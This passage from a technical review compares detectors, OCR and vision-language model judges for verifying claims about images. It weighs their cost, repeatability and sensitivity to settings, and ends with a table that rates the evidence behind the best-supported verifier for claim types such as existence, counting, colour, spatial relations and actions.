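A system that uses a detector may be expensive to run even though the detector itself is cheap. Yang and colleagues estimate that the full OmniHallu costs six times as much per sample as a self-check and takes five times as long. It makes five to eight model calls instead of one, because VLMs still split the text, prepare the inputs and make the final decision. Checking their whole benchmark of 10,000 samples costs about $1,200, or $500 if the small judge handles the easy cases first. These figures do not give the cost of a detector alone. For a single step, a specialised model can be far faster. In the GUIDED experiments, CLIP compared attributes in 0.2 seconds per image, while LLaVA-1.6 took 35 seconds.

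Bounding boxes also make errors easier to diagnose, such as when GenEval's detector labelled a dining table as a bench. A model judge may give a plausible one-sentence reason that isn't the cause of its verdict. Soft-TIFA's separate questions at least show which part of the prompt the image failed to match.

A detector run with the same weights, image, query and threshold returns the same boxes, apart from small numerical differences. A hosted VLM can change without notice or disappear, which is why Kamath and colleagues recommend open models for evaluation. An open VLM with fixed settings can be as repeatable as a detector.

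Repeatable verdicts can still depend heavily on the settings. In *Beyond Seeing*, adding two written examples to the prompt raised the number of initially rejected pairs from 568 to 1,254. Detectors have equivalent problems in GenEval's count threshold and Grounding DINO's sensitivity to wording.

### The better-supported verifier for each type of claim

In the table below, "moderate" means at least one experiment compared the relevant kinds of verifier on the same material. "Weak" means the evidence is indirect or comes from separate tests. "Strong" would require several comparisons of current tools and current VLMs on the same human-labelled claims, and no claim type has that yet.

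| Claim type | Better-supported verifier | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Detector, with a VLM to recheck empty results | Moderate | Tools improve a judge's verdicts, but a VLM trained to judge presence beat SAM 3's presence output |
| Absence | Detector with a presence output, with a VLM to inspect any box | Weak | SAM 3 greatly reduced false finds in apartments, but the VLM it was compared with read only captions |
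| Count, up to about ten | Strong current VLM | Weak | The best VLM was exact on 92% of photos, in a test without detectors |
| Larger count | Strong VLM or dedicated counter, with a margin for error | Moderate | On the same photos, the best VLM was exact on 51% and the best counter on 38% |
| Colour, material or pattern | VLM or VQA model, after a detector finds the object | Moderate | Detectors often ignore the adjective in a query |
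| Quoted text | OCR, with exact matching for numbers | Moderate for print, weak for street signs | Conventional OCR did not restore misspelled words, though one general VLM did equally well |
| Left, right, above or below | Box coordinates | Moderate | They agreed with people better than GPT-4V did, but GPT-4V is an old judge |
| Depth, contact or support | VLM that sees the whole image | Weak | Boxes leave out the evidence, but VLMs also make many spatial errors |
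| Action | VLM, given the person's box | Moderate | The box raised exact answers from 20–26% to about 35% |
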